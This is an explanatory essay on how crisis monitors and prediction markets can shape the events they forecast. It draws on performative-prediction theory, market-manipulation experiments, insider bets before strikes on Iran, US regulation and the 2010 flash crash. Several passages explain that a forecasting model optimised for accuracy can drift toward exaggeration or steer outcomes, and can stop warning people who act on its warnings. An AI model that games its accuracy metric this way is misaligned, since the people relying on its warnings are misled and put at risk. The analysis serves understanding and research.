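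The two durable scores describe the same governments with the same plans. A monitor that showed 79 would be well calibrated, because strikes would follow about 79% of such readings, and a monitor that showed 10 would be just as well calibrated. Checking their accuracy would not reveal that the risk of strikes is 69 percentage points higher with the first monitor.

### Why checking accuracy hides the influence

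Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, describes the pull of a forecast with a single number, a, between 0 and 1:

New chance = a × forecast + (1 − a) × old chance

If a is 0, the forecast has no effect, and if a is 1, whatever the forecaster says comes true. Chan calls this the drift model.

Suppose a forecast moves the true chance of a crisis toward the published figure by a fraction, a, of the gap between them. If a = 0.5 and the true chance is 30%, a monitor that exaggerates by 20 points and publishes 50% raises the chance to 40%. Anyone who later compares the forecast with how often such events happened will find an error of 10 points and conclude that the monitor is slightly alarmist, when it actually exaggerated by 20 points and added 10 points of real danger. The visible error is (1 − a) times the exaggeration, so a monitor with more influence appears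 more accurate. With a = 0.9, the same exaggeration would leave an error of only 2 points.

The drift model also removes the incentive to be honest. Normally a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by stating the true probability. Suppose the true chance is 70% and a is 0.5. An honest forecast of 70% leaves the chance unchanged and has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A forecast of 100% raises the chance to 85% and has a better expected score of 0.15. When the true chance is below 50%, the forecaster does better by forecasting too low, and at 30% the best forecast is 0%.

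Chan then adds an auditor, who sometimes catches a misreport and fines the forecaster, and who is more likely to catch larger misreports. In the example above, a fine whose expected size is the square of the misreport would lower the forecaster's best forecast from 100% to 80%, still ten points too high. Larger fines bring it closer to 70%, but none makes honesty exactly the best policy unless the true chance is 50% or the outcome is already certain. A flat fee combined with audits does make honesty the best policy. However, the auditor needs some idea of what the chance was before the forecast, and the difficulty in the drift model is that the record doesn't contain it.

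Even an honest developer who tries several versions of a monitor and keeps the one with the best Brier score would drift the same way without meaning to, if the monitor had real influence. Nobody knows how large that influence, a, is for any crisis monitor, and it may be close to zero.

### Loop gain

The drift model covers one forecast and one outcome, but a monitor that updates every half hour can react to its own effects. The key quantity is then the loop gain, g, which is the number of points that a one-point rise in one score adds to the next.

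Suppose that outside events, such as the arrival of an aircraft carrier, push a score up by 10 points and keep pushing, and that g is 0.5. The 10 points alarm people enough to add 5, those 5 add 2.5, and so on. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which approaches 20. For any lasting shock x and any positive gain below 1, the rule is:

Total rise = x ÷ (1 − g)

The gain is the fraction of each rise in the score that feeds back as a further rise. With a gain of 0.2, a lasting 10-point shock raises the score by 12.5 points in total. With a gain of 0.8 the total is 50 points, and with 0.9 it is 100, the whole scale. At a gain of 1 or more, each further rise is at least as large as the one before, so the score keeps climbing until it reaches its ceiling or people stop responding. After a brief glitch, a loop with a gain below 1 still produces echoes, but they die out.

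Gain is negative when a higher score leads people to calm things down. With g at −0.5, a 10-point shock ends up raising the score by 6.7 points. A gain below −1 makes the score swing up and down by growing amounts, as might happen if officials overreacted to every alarm and then relaxed too far.

In the three-forecast example, the gain at each fixed point is the steepness of the response there. At a score of 10 the gain is about 0.05, so shocks hardly grow. At 79 it is 0.49, and shocks roughly double. At 50 it is 1.6, so the score can't stay there. The loop in a single crisis can therefore be harmless in quiet weeks and dangerous when the score is in the middle of the scale.

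Under StrikeRadar's published formula, the multiplier is 1.35 when three signals are high, so a one-point rise in the oil signal lifts the score by 0.16 × 1.35, or about 0.22 points. For the loop to run away through oil alone, each extra point on the display would have to raise the oil signal by about 4.6 points, which seems very unlikely. Traders would also have to keep pushing the price up, since the effect of a single jump fades after about a week.

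Reaching a gain of 1 would take a smaller response from the three headline signals. When all three rise by one point, the score rises by 0.73 points, so each would need to rise by 1.4 points for every point the score rises. The score is most vulnerable to feedback at the multiplier's thresholds. In the worked example of StrikeRadar's formula, one extra point on Polymarket added eight points to the score. A researcher who measured the gain from small changes well away from a threshold would miss this jump.

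### Performative prediction

The standard machine-learning method assumes that a model doesn't affect the data it learns from. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt dropped this assumption and called the resulting problem performative prediction. Their framework adds a distribution map, which gives, for each possible model, the data that people will generate once that model is in use. For example, a bank that rates an applicant as risky charges more interest, and the higher payments make a default more likely.

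The usual remedy for changing data is to retrain the model on the newest data and release it again. Perdomo and his co-authors asked when this process settles down. Their answer involves three quantities:

- ε (epsilon) is how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model.
- β (beta) is how strongly a shift in the data pulls on the retrained model.
- γ (gamma) is how sharply the model's errors grow as it moves away from its best setting, which holds it in place.

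Retraining converges on a single stable model if ε is smaller than γ ÷ β. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ ÷ γ. If εβ ÷ γ is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance by a factor of at least 1,000.

In a simple example, a model forecasts a town's daily fuel sales. Without a forecast the town would buy 50,000 litres, but people hoard when they expect others to, so every litre forecast adds half a litre of sales. A first forecast of 80,000 leads to sales of 90,000. The retrained model predicts 90,000, sales reach 95,000, and the process settles at 100,000, where the forecast is perfectly accurate but has doubled the town's sales. With the usual squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that ε, here 0.5, is below 1. ε therefore plays exactly the same role as the loop gain g.

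That model is stable, meaning the data it helps to create give no reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a model to an echo chamber. An optimal model, by contrast, is the one with the smallest error after everyone has reacted to it. A forecaster can reduce error by learning, or fitting the world as it is, and by steering, or pushing the world towards something easier to predict. Standard machine learning had studied only learning.

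Steering would be alarming in a crisis monitor, but it would also be hard to carry out. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finding the optimal model usually means exploring the whole distribution map. For a war monitor, that would mean publishing many different scores to see how many wars followed each. The basic framework also assumes that people react to every model as if it were the first, whereas readers of a war dashboard remember the last false alarm. The best-known dashboards don't retrain in this sense either. The closest example is Back's recalibration of StrikeRadar's levels after the February strikes, which he did once, by hand.

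### Calibrated forecasts can always be found

The 1954 proofs require people's response to a forecast to be continuous, and the retraining result requires an even smoother response. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts, however abruptly people react, as long as the outcome stays within a fixed range and the forecaster can try repeatedly.

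The forecaster makes predictions one at a time and keeps a running tally of past errors, giving the most weight to errors from forecasts close to the value being considered. If forecasts near one value have been too low and forecasts near a higher value too high, the forecaster picks the value between them where the weighted errors balance. After enough rounds, the forecaster keeps all the rules it has used and chooses one at random for each new forecast.

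Choosing the forecast at random gets around the jump. With the mediator who steps in above 50, a monitor could publish 50 about three-quarters of the time and 51 the rest. War would then have a 60% chance after a 50 and a 20% chance after a 51, which averages out at about 50%, matching the average forecast. An auditor who checked the 50s and 51s separately would see that both were badly wrong. Perdomo's guarantee covers only checks that treat nearly identical forecasts nearly alike, so it does not cover this one.

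The example also suggests why calibration is a poor goal here. If the monitor always published a score of 51, the mediator would always step in, and the chance of war would be 20%. The score would be 31 points too high, but the world would be much safer.

Perdomo makes a related point with an event whose chance is always one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it when the forecast is higher. The calibrated forecaster ends up hovering around 50%, with a Brier score of 0.25, the worst available. A forecast of 0% would have scored 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% of the time, and so would a forecast of 100%, because the event would then happen 99% of the time. If the event is a war, near-certain peace and near-certain war score equally well, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer peace.

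The theorem is of limited practical use for crisis monitors. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving the error takes four times as many attempts. World Monitor's audit covered only 32 forecasts. The proof also assumes people respond to a given forecast the same way every time, but governments learn from one crisis to the next.

### Why people overweight a public number

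All these models take the public's response as given. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), offered a reason why it might be stronger than a score deserves. In their model, everyone wants to act on the truth but also wants to match what others do. Each person has some private information and also sees a public signal. Precision measures how reliable each source is (it is 1 divided by the variance of the source's error). The weight that people end up giving the public signal is:

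Weight = P ÷ (P + (1 − r) × Q)

P is the precision of the public signal, Q is the precision of each person's private information, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about matching others. Someone who cares only about the truth has an r of 0 and gives the public signal a weight of P ÷ (P + Q), which is 50% if both sources are equally precise. With r at 0.75, the weight rises to 80%, even though the signal is no more precise. People give it the extra weight because they know everyone else has seen it, which makes it a better guide than their private information to what others will do.

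A dashboard can make traders' actions less accurate. Suppose that it is a tenth as precise as what each trader already knows, and r is 0.75. The best estimate of the truth would give the dashboard a weight of 9%, but the traders give it 29%. The average squared distance between their actions and the truth is then a third larger than it would be without the dashboard. A dashboard half as precise as the traders' own information would leave this average unchanged, and a more precise one would reduce it.

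Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that public signals do harm only in a narrow set of cases. Making a public signal slightly more precise does damage only if the signal is less than an eighth as precise as private information, and a signal at least as precise as private information is always better than none. Svensson had in mind central banks, which usually know more about the economy than any one trader does. His argument applies less clearly to war dashboards. Most visitors know almost nothing about American plans, so even a crude score may improve on their guesses. Oil traders and airline security teams have better sources, and for them the dashboard could be imprecise enough to do harm if they also need to anticipate a less informed crowd.

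Morris and Shin had assumed that matching others is worth something to each person but nothing to society as a whole. George-Marios Angeletos and Alessandro Pavan (2007) showed that the value of public information depends on how the coordination people seek compares with the coordination that would serve everyone best. By that test, a score is useful when it helps a city evacuate together, but not when it sends everyone to the petrol station on the same afternoon.

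Laboratory evidence suggests that the formula also overstates the effect. Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann (2014) had volunteers play a game close to Morris and Shin's. The players gave the public signal more weight than private information of the same precision, but less than the theory predicts. This is consistent with people thinking only a step or two ahead about what others will do. But the stakes were small, and people who think missiles are coming may behave differently.

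Morris and Shin's model explains overreaction but contains no feedback, because the truth stays fixed whatever people do. In a crisis, overreaction could feed back into the crisis itself, because people who give a score three times the weight it deserves will move oil prices and headlines further than it justifies. That would raise the loop gain.

### Forecasts that prompt their own prevention

A warning is often most useful when people act on it and prevent what it predicted. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts two hospital models. One estimates which patients are likely to return soon after discharge so that staff can follow up with them, and if the follow-up succeeds, the forecast turns out wrong. The other estimates which patients are likely to die. If a high estimate leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient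 dies and the forecast looks right. Ordinary accuracy checks would favour the second model, even though the first is the one that helps patients.

A monitor can score very badly when its warning works. If it shows an 80% chance of war and frightened mediators cut the real chance to 10%, its expected Brier score is 0.58, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%. Training a monitor to improve this score would therefore teach it to stop warning people who act on its warnings.

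*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes forecasting the outcome separately for each possible response. Its example is Covid-19. Suppose that officials impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many cases above 50%, and that distancing always works. No single forecast can be right, because a high one triggers the distancing that prevents the cases, while a low one leads to no distancing and many cases. But a pair of forecasts can be right if it predicts many cases without distancing and few with it. Climate scientists already publish temperature forecasts this way, for different paths of future emissions. A crisis monitor could show, say, a 60% risk if talks stay suspended and 20% if they resume, instead of a single figure that includes an unstated guess about whether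 they will resume.

The proposal doesn't remove the incentive to mislead. Suppose a government will choose whichever option a forecaster rates as more likely to bring peace, and the true chances are 50% for negotiation and 25% for a blockade. An honest forecaster leads the government to negotiate and gets an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who falsely gives negotiation a 20% chance, but correctly gives the blockade 25%, leads the government to choose the blockade and gets an expected score of 0.19. Nobody tests the false claim, because the government doesn't negotiate. Boeken and colleagues' main fix is to pay the forecaster mostly according to how well the decision turns out, with a smaller reward for accuracy. That could work for a paid adviser, but it is hard to see who would pay a free website this way.

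Above all, the proposal assumes what Boeken and colleagues call forecast-invariance, meaning that once the response is known, the forecast has no further effect on the outcome. The score must therefore affect the chance of war only through the responses that the monitor lists. If the monitor lists only whether talks resume, and Iranian commanders disperse their missiles because they have seen the 60% forecast, the forecast has changed the danger in a way that the monitor doesn't account for. Adding missile dispersal to the list fixes this, but oil traders, airlines and militias may also react in ways that change the danger, and each response added multiplies the number of forecasts to publish.

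The response must also not share a hidden cause with the outcome. Governments often evacuate embassies because they have secret warning of an attack, so wars would follow evacuations even if evacuations did not cause them. A monitor that published a high chance of war "if embassies evacuate" might then deter a government from taking a sensible precaution. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. It is easiest to defend for a decision made by a single official body with a short list of options, and hardest to defend for the behavior of a crowd.

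## Betting odds as a public measure of war risk

In prediction markets, traders set the escalation score by buying and selling, whereas StrikeRadar uses a formula. On Polymarket and its main rival, Kalshi, each contract is based on a yes-or-no question with a deadline, and people can trade it with one another until the market closes (Horvitz, 2026, *Can prediction markets create the future they predict?*).

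Suppose one trader offers 10 cents for "yes" on a US strike by 28 February, and another offers 90 cents for "no". Whoever is right collects the combined dollar. A newcomer who puts the chance of a strike at 20% will buy "yes", because she expects to collect 20 cents on average for every 10 she spends, and her buying pushes the price of "yes" up. A newcomer who puts the chance at 5% will buy "no" and push the price of "yes" down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, so a rich trader's opinion counts for more than a poor one's.

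### Reading a price as a probability

Polymarket ran several contracts on a US strike on Iran, each with its own deadline. The dashboard *US Strikes Iran By...?* listed their prices on 25 February. If a strike had happened on 10 March, every contract with a later deadline would have paid out, so subtracting the price for each deadline from the price for the next gives the chance that traders assigned to a strike between the two dates.

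| Deadline | Price of "yes" | Implied chance of a first strike in the period ending then |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 10 cents | 10% |
| 15 March | 47 cents | 37% |
| 31 March | 61 cents | 14% |
| 30 June | 69 cents | 8% |

Traders thought a strike was most likely in the first half of March, and gave a 31% chance of no strike before July. The attack came on 28 February, so they were badly wrong judged by the first contract but roughly right judged by the third. A monitor that displays a single figure has to choose a deadline, and on 25 February it would have shown visitors 10% or 61% depending only on that choice.

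Total trading in contracts on the strike date rose from $370 million on 23 February to $422 million on 25 February. Trading in the 28 February contract alone had reached $36 million by 22 February. By mid-May, according to CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026), Polymarket's users had bet more than $1 billion on military decisions and outcomes since the start of the year. Trading volume counts a contract each time it changes hands, so the money at risk at any moment was smaller.

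The price itself also became news. On 22 February the same dashboard ran an article on why Polymarket had priced a strike by the 28th at 20%. Two days later, after Trump said publicly that he was weighing a limited strike, it reported in a headline that the market had surged to 52%, but didn't name the deadline. The figure means little without one.

A price can differ from a probability even when everyone knows the deadline. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites a study of the 2024 US election by Joshua Clinton and Taeyoung Huang, which found that on 62 of the 65 days checked, the prices of Trump and Harris contracts did not add up to a dollar on at least one major platform. Prices also reflect traders' guesses about how the exchange will settle the bet. On Polymarket, holders of a token called UMA vote on disputed outcomes.

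In June 2025, American aircraft bombed Iran's underground nuclear plant at Fordow. Polymarket offered a contract on whether the plant had been destroyed. According to *Profiting from War*, an investigation by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective with the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, "yes" fell to between 25 and 33 cents in the following days because nobody could tell whether the damage would count as destruction. The bombing was already over, so traders were betting on how the contract would be settled.

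### Prices as points of coordination

Nechepurenko's main argument is that a visible price is both a forecast and a public signal, with added authority because people have bet money on it. The price can therefore become a focal point, Thomas Schelling's term for an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

He states a condition for a price to have this influence:

(change in the outcome for each unit change in the price) × (volatility of the price) > δ

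Here δ (delta) is the smallest effect that counts as meaningful. If the outcome is the chance of a strike, the first term is the steepness of the response, which also sets the loop gain. Nechepurenko adds up the responses of officials and other elites, the media, voters and traders, weighting each group by its power over the outcome, and argues from earlier research that elites respond far more than voters do. The second term is an odd choice because a contract that stayed at 90 cents for a month would have almost no volatility and so would fail the test, even though a month at 90% might persuade a government to evacuate its embassy.

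Since nobody can observe the first term directly, he proposes a Signal Credibility Index to predict which price moves people will act on:

Index = persistence × agreement × breadth

- Persistence is the variance of price changes over 30 minutes, divided by six times the variance over five minutes. It equals 1 if each move is unrelated to the last, exceeds 1 if moves build on one another, and falls below 1 if they reverse.
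- Agreement is the gap between the money spent buying and the money from selling, divided by their total.
- Breadth is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each trader's share of the money. It is close to 1 with many small traders and 0 with only one.

For example, if a price move has a persistence of 1.2, with $8 million of buying, $2 million of selling, and ten traders who each trade the same amount, then agreement is 0.6, breadth is 0.9, and the index is 0.65. If a single trader had done all the buying and selling, the index would be 0 however long the move lasted.

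Nechepurenko applies the index to Polymarket's contract on a Trump victory in 2024, using price data from K. P. Tsang and Z. Yang.

| Event | Immediate change | Change after four hours | Estimated index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Trump debate, June | +11.1 points | +2.0 points | 0.15 |
| Attempt to assassinate Trump, July | +10.9 points | +10.9 points | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal, July | −3.9 points | −2.0 points | 0.22 |

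The debate and the assassination attempt moved the price almost equally at first, but only the second move lasted, so Nechepurenko predicts that only the second would have led donors and party leaders to reorganise their plans. But in a separate contract, the odds that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% before the debate to 33% during it and about 50% the next day, and he did withdraw. Nechepurenko does not claim that the odds caused the withdrawal.

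The index values are weaker evidence than their two decimal places suggest. Tsang and Yang didn't report how concentrated the trading was, so Nechepurenko gave all three events the same breadth, and he estimated agreement from the pair's verbal descriptions. He gives no value for the threshold above which a signal is supposed to matter. More importantly, he did not measure how any donor, official or journalist responded to a price, and he calls the size of the effect an open question. The donors who deserted Biden had watched the same debate as the traders, so they may have been reacting to the debate rather than to the prices.

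His strongest example of influence comes from finance. After a high inflation figure in April 2024, the implied chance of an interest-rate cut in June fell from about 50% to 19.4% in a day, and traders and firms adjusted their positions to the new probability. But the people watching that probability also set the prices it concerned, whereas few people who watch odds on a war can start or stop one.

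His point about timing does apply to war. Journalists cited Polymarket's presidential odds most heavily from June to August 2024, when the market was thin and a modest order could move the price sharply. Trading was much deeper by October. A contract on a sudden crisis is likely to follow the same pattern, but faster, with public attention peaking before many traders have arrived.

### How long a false price lasts

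If a thin market can mislead the public, it matters how quickly other traders correct it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran the first large field experiment on the question. They used Manifold, a site where users bet with a platform currency that could be converted into charity donations at the time. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets, many of them on politics and on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, to three groups. They bought "yes" in the first group until the price rose five percentage points, bought "no" in the second until it fell five points, and left the third alone.

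The bets contained no information, so the trades themselves caused any lasting difference between the groups. The gap between the first two groups shrank from 10 points to about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Other traders had undone less than half of the change in two months.

Some markets recovered faster than others. The table shows the gap that remained after a week, grouped by each market's state when the researchers placed their bet.

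| Feature | Gap in markets with the feature | Gap in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 5.3 points | 7.7 points |
| High trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points |
| Many traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
| Many comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, but all four are in the direction that Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicted. In that model, traders correct a false price because they can profit from doing so, but they don't correct it fully when they treat the price as evidence. If everyone believed whatever the price implied, the false price would never fade. An outside estimate such as Metaculus's gives traders something to check the price against. A war dashboard would be a poor substitute if, like StrikeRadar, it used the betting odds as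 an input.

Rasooly and Rozzi tested only small markets. They left out any that would have cost more than 200 units of the currency, about $2, to move, and the average market had 27 traders. A follow-up on 110 markets gave broadly similar results. It used a currency redeemable for dollars and shifted prices by four points, at an average cost of $15.72 a bet. Shifting a contract that has seen $36 million of trading would cost far more, and traders would probably correct the price sooner. In an older experiment, the economist Colin Camerer placed bets at racetracks and then cancelled them, and the effect vanished in about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi's results are a better guide to a contract on an obscure border clash, which might have only a few dozen traders and no other public forecast.

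A simulation from January 2026 covers the opposite case, a very rich trader in a market of well-informed people. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, had 100 simulated bettors trade on an election alongside one "whale", who held a large share of the money and a fixed, mistaken belief. Each bettor's order grew with her money and with the distance between her belief and the price. When buying and selling balance, this gives:

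Price error = whale's share of the money × whale's misjudgement

In the simulations, the whale needed about 40% of all the money to cause what the researchers call meaningful error. That figure depends on how mistaken the whale was. Its estimate was off by 10 points, so 40% of the money corresponds to an error of only 4 points. By the same formula, a manipulator who bet as if a 10% chance of war were 90% could move the price 4 points with just 5% of the money. The formula is approximate, and less accurate at such extremes, but it suggests that 40% isn't a safe threshold against deliberate manipulation.

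Smart and colleagues also found that a whale's distortion of the price lasted longer when other bettors were slow to change their minds or relied heavily on the market price. Otherwise the price recovered quickly, which seems to conflict with the Manifold results. The results probably differ because every simulated bettor received a fresh, fairly accurate signal of the truth at each step. Most people who bet on whether a president will order a strike get no such signal, and the few who do are insiders. Well-informed bettors in the simulation earned more when a whale had distorted the price, so a whale makes trading more profitable for insiders.

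### Bets placed before the strikes

In October 2026, Overton and Pan reported in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* that bets predicting the war rose sharply about an hour before the strikes of 28 February. A parallel version with the same title for the charity Action on Armed Violence (Overton, 2026) also examined the profits of newly created accounts.

The pattern had appeared eight months earlier, before the bombing of Fordow. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective traced a user called "Skoobidoobnj", who about ten hours before the raid began betting that the United States would strike Iran before midnight. The user staked nearly $9,000 in increasingly large bets, at odds of about one to ten, and won over $100,000. A second user, "0xoracle", who had never bet before that day, staked almost $4,000, the last of it an hour before the strikes, and won more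 than $20,000.

To see whether such cases were typical, the Collective looked at bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes that the market gave a 35% chance or less. At those odds, no more than about a third should win, but more than half of the bets on military events did. The analytics firm Bubblemaps linked nine accounts that made over $2.4 million, almost all of it on US military operations. CBS News put the win rate of the suspected insiders' accounts at 98%.

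These figures are suggestive, but they are weaker evidence than they look. A hundred bets on the same air raid win or lose together, so a hundred wins are closer to one success than to a hundred. An investigator who searches for suspicious winners will find some accounts with high win rates by luck alone. A surge in betting an hour before an attack could include bets from amateurs who had spotted unusual military flights, or from traders following the price.

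Prosecutors have supplied better evidence that some leaks are real. Israel indicted a reservist for allegedly betting on military information. The United States charged a special forces soldier who allegedly made more than $400,000 betting on the operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He says he is innocent, and the court set his trial for December 2026. A Pentagon official told CBS that the soldier was a "small fish" among dozens of similar cases.

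An insider's bet improves a market's forecast because it moves the price towards the truth. Before the Iran war, that improvement came very late. The price of a strike by 28 February fell from 20 cents to 10 between the 22nd and the 25th, so three days before the attack it was moving the wrong way. Even a price that became accurate only an hour before an attack could still prompt a family in Tehran to go to a shelter.

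A surge in betting could also warn the target. Suppose an air-defence commander puts the chance of an attack that night at 10%, and a surge is ten times as likely on a night with an attack as on a night without one. A surge should then raise his estimate to about 53%. He might disperse his missiles, making the raid less effective, or launch them first, in which case the bet would have helped to start the fighting. The February strikes still killed Khamenei, so if the surge did offer a warning, it was missed or did not protect him. A surge is also less informative if anyone can fake one, and a careful insider will split up his bets so that the price barely moves.

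A more direct feedback loop arises when people can affect the events they bet on. Koppl (2026) argues in *Big Players ravage prediction markets*, an article with the economist Steve Hanke, that prices track the truth for hurricanes, which no trader can steer, but not for events that officials can both bet on and decide. Small traders then put their effort into guessing what the powerful will do. The Fordow bet depended on whether bombs fell before midnight. Delaying a raid by a few hours takes much less power than ordering one and is much less wrong, so an official seems more likely to do that for $100,000 than to start a war.

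### The case for war markets

Supporters mainly argue that these markets are accurate and fast. Nechepurenko cites a long-run study of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, whose prices were closer to election results than polls were in 451 of 596 comparisons made more than 100 days before the vote. Prices can also change within seconds of a headline, while experts take days to write an assessment. Rasooly and Rozzi add that for many conflicts a betting market is the only public source of a probability. Without these imperfect estimates, people near a possible war may have to rely on rumour.

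Betting markets' record of accuracy comes mostly from elections, where thousands of voters each know a little, whereas a decision to bomb is made by a handful of people who are trying to keep it secret. The Iowa exchange also limited each trader to a small stake. Clinton and Huang compared platforms in the 2024 election and found that 93% of markets on PredictIt, which had capped positions at $850, predicted the outcome better than chance, against 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, the largest and most quoted. The platforms differ in many ways, so this doesn't prove that caps improve forecasts. Another team, led by Rajiv Sethi, tested whether a trader could profit by betting on a forecast, and by that measure markets beat statistical models built from polls.

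Nechepurenko replies that accuracy is the wrong test for a price that people act on, and the models of self-fulfilling forecasts also support this conclusion. His theory still lacks a measured case, but Rasooly and Rozzi's method could be adapted to find one. They moved hundreds of prices at random and recorded only what happened to the prices. A researcher who also recorded news coverage, commodity prices or embassy notices after each random shift could estimate how far behaviour follows the odds. Doing this with live war contracts would be reckless if the theory is right, so contracts on elections or interest rates would be a better place to start.

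Suspicion of war markets predates Polymarket. In 2003 the US government cancelled a planned Policy Analysis Market amid fears that terrorists would trade to mislead people about their plans. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned at the time of "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm". The planned market would not have allowed bets on where or when terrorists would strike, but the objection applies fairly well to a market that takes bets on bombing dates.

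### US rules on war contracts

On 4 December 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives exchanges, approved a final rule that sets a case-by-case test for which event contracts the exchanges may list. In 2024 the Commission had proposed treating every contract on war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or illegal conduct as contrary to the public interest. Under its new chairman, Michael Selig, it withdrew that proposal in February 2026 and proposed the case-by-case test in June (Gayed 2026, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*).

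Under the test, the Commission first asks whether a contract involves one of the five listed activities. If it does, the Commission then decides whether the contract is contrary to the public interest, and no exchange may list a contract that is. According to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), the Commission will weigh the risks of manipulation and inside information against benefits such as hedging. The rule doesn't yet apply because it takes effect 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register.

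A contract now "involves" war only if an event in a war determines who gets paid. A bet on a US strike on Iran clearly qualifies for review. A bet on whether oil will pass $120 doesn't, even if a war is the main reason the price might rise that far. A contract on whether Iran's supreme leader leaves office by a certain date could be argued either way, because a leader can leave by resigning, but an air strike removed him in February.

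The Commission's review deadlines suit long-term contracts better than war bets. It must begin a review within ten days of a listing and may take up to 90 days. Unless the exchange suspends trading during the review, a contract on a strike within the next two weeks could open, attract millions of dollars and pay out before the Commission ruled on it.

Anonymity matters at least as much for insider betting. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective noted that in June 2026 Kalshi required proof of identity at registration, while Polymarket did not and paid winnings in cryptocurrency. A separate CFTC rule from November makes exchanges collect data on traders' identities. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) gives 29 January 2027 as the start date for the new reporting. The rule should help investigators find a soldier who bets on his own mission, but only on exchanges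 that the CFTC supervises, and only after other people have seen the price move.

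## Flash crashes and false headlines in financial markets

Regulators can usually find out who traded what, and when, in share and futures markets, so these markets have the best records of price falls that caused further falls and of false statements that moved prices within minutes. None of the cases below began with a crisis monitor, but they provide measurements of the size and timing of steps in the feedback loop that are hard to observe on a war dashboard.

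### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5–6% in about four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of the loss in the next fifteen. No news explained either move. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the index, or to protect themselves against a fall, without trading the shares themselves. Each contract was then worth roughly $55,000.

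The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, went further, using records of every E-mini trade and the account behind it. The main steps, in New York time, were these:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company, starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, as insurance for shares it owns |
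| 2:32–2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts |
| 2:42 | The steep fall begins |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast automated traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy have shrunk to under 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices steady and then rise |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its level before the fall |

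The program aimed to sell 9% of the whole market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. Heavy trading therefore made it sell faster, even when traders were only passing on contracts it had just sold. If each contract changed hands ten more times within the minute, one sale would add 11 contracts to the volume and the program would respond by selling another 0.99 of a contract, a loop gain of almost 1. The figure of ten is invented, but the 27,000 contracts traded for a net purchase of 200 suggest that traders passed many contracts on.

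Fast traders could not have absorbed the sale. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they had traded over the previous three days. Of the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounts had handled about a third of all trading, yet together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The slower accounts that traded in the same way, which the researchers call market makers, never held more than 1,500. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further.

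Kirilenko and colleagues found no good evidence that the fast traders panicked or that anybody changed their programs. As the price fell, the second-by-second relation between these traders' holdings and the price stayed much the same as on the three previous days. They normally buy just before a rise and sell just before a fall. Over those three days they did 34% of the buying at the sellers' asking price, but 58% of it in the last 100 contracts before that price went up. The market makers' pattern did change during the crash. A loop's gain can therefore rise sharply without any change in how its most active participants behave. The same trading rules were harmless on 5 May but took part in a crash on 6 May, when there were too few buyers.

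The pause came from a safeguard against another loop. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. The exchange's computer stops trading for five seconds when a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points. People can still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the reopening price.

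Individual shares had no such pause, and many kept falling while the E-mini recovered. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 a minute later. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

### The dispute over the cause

The CFTC and SEC blamed the large sale, which came on a day when the market was already unsettled and buyers were scarce. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, replied that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the worst three and a half minutes and did more than half its selling while prices were rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and customer, but its figures count against the view that the fund was the sole cause. They are consistent with the view that the fund started a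 process that other traders kept going.

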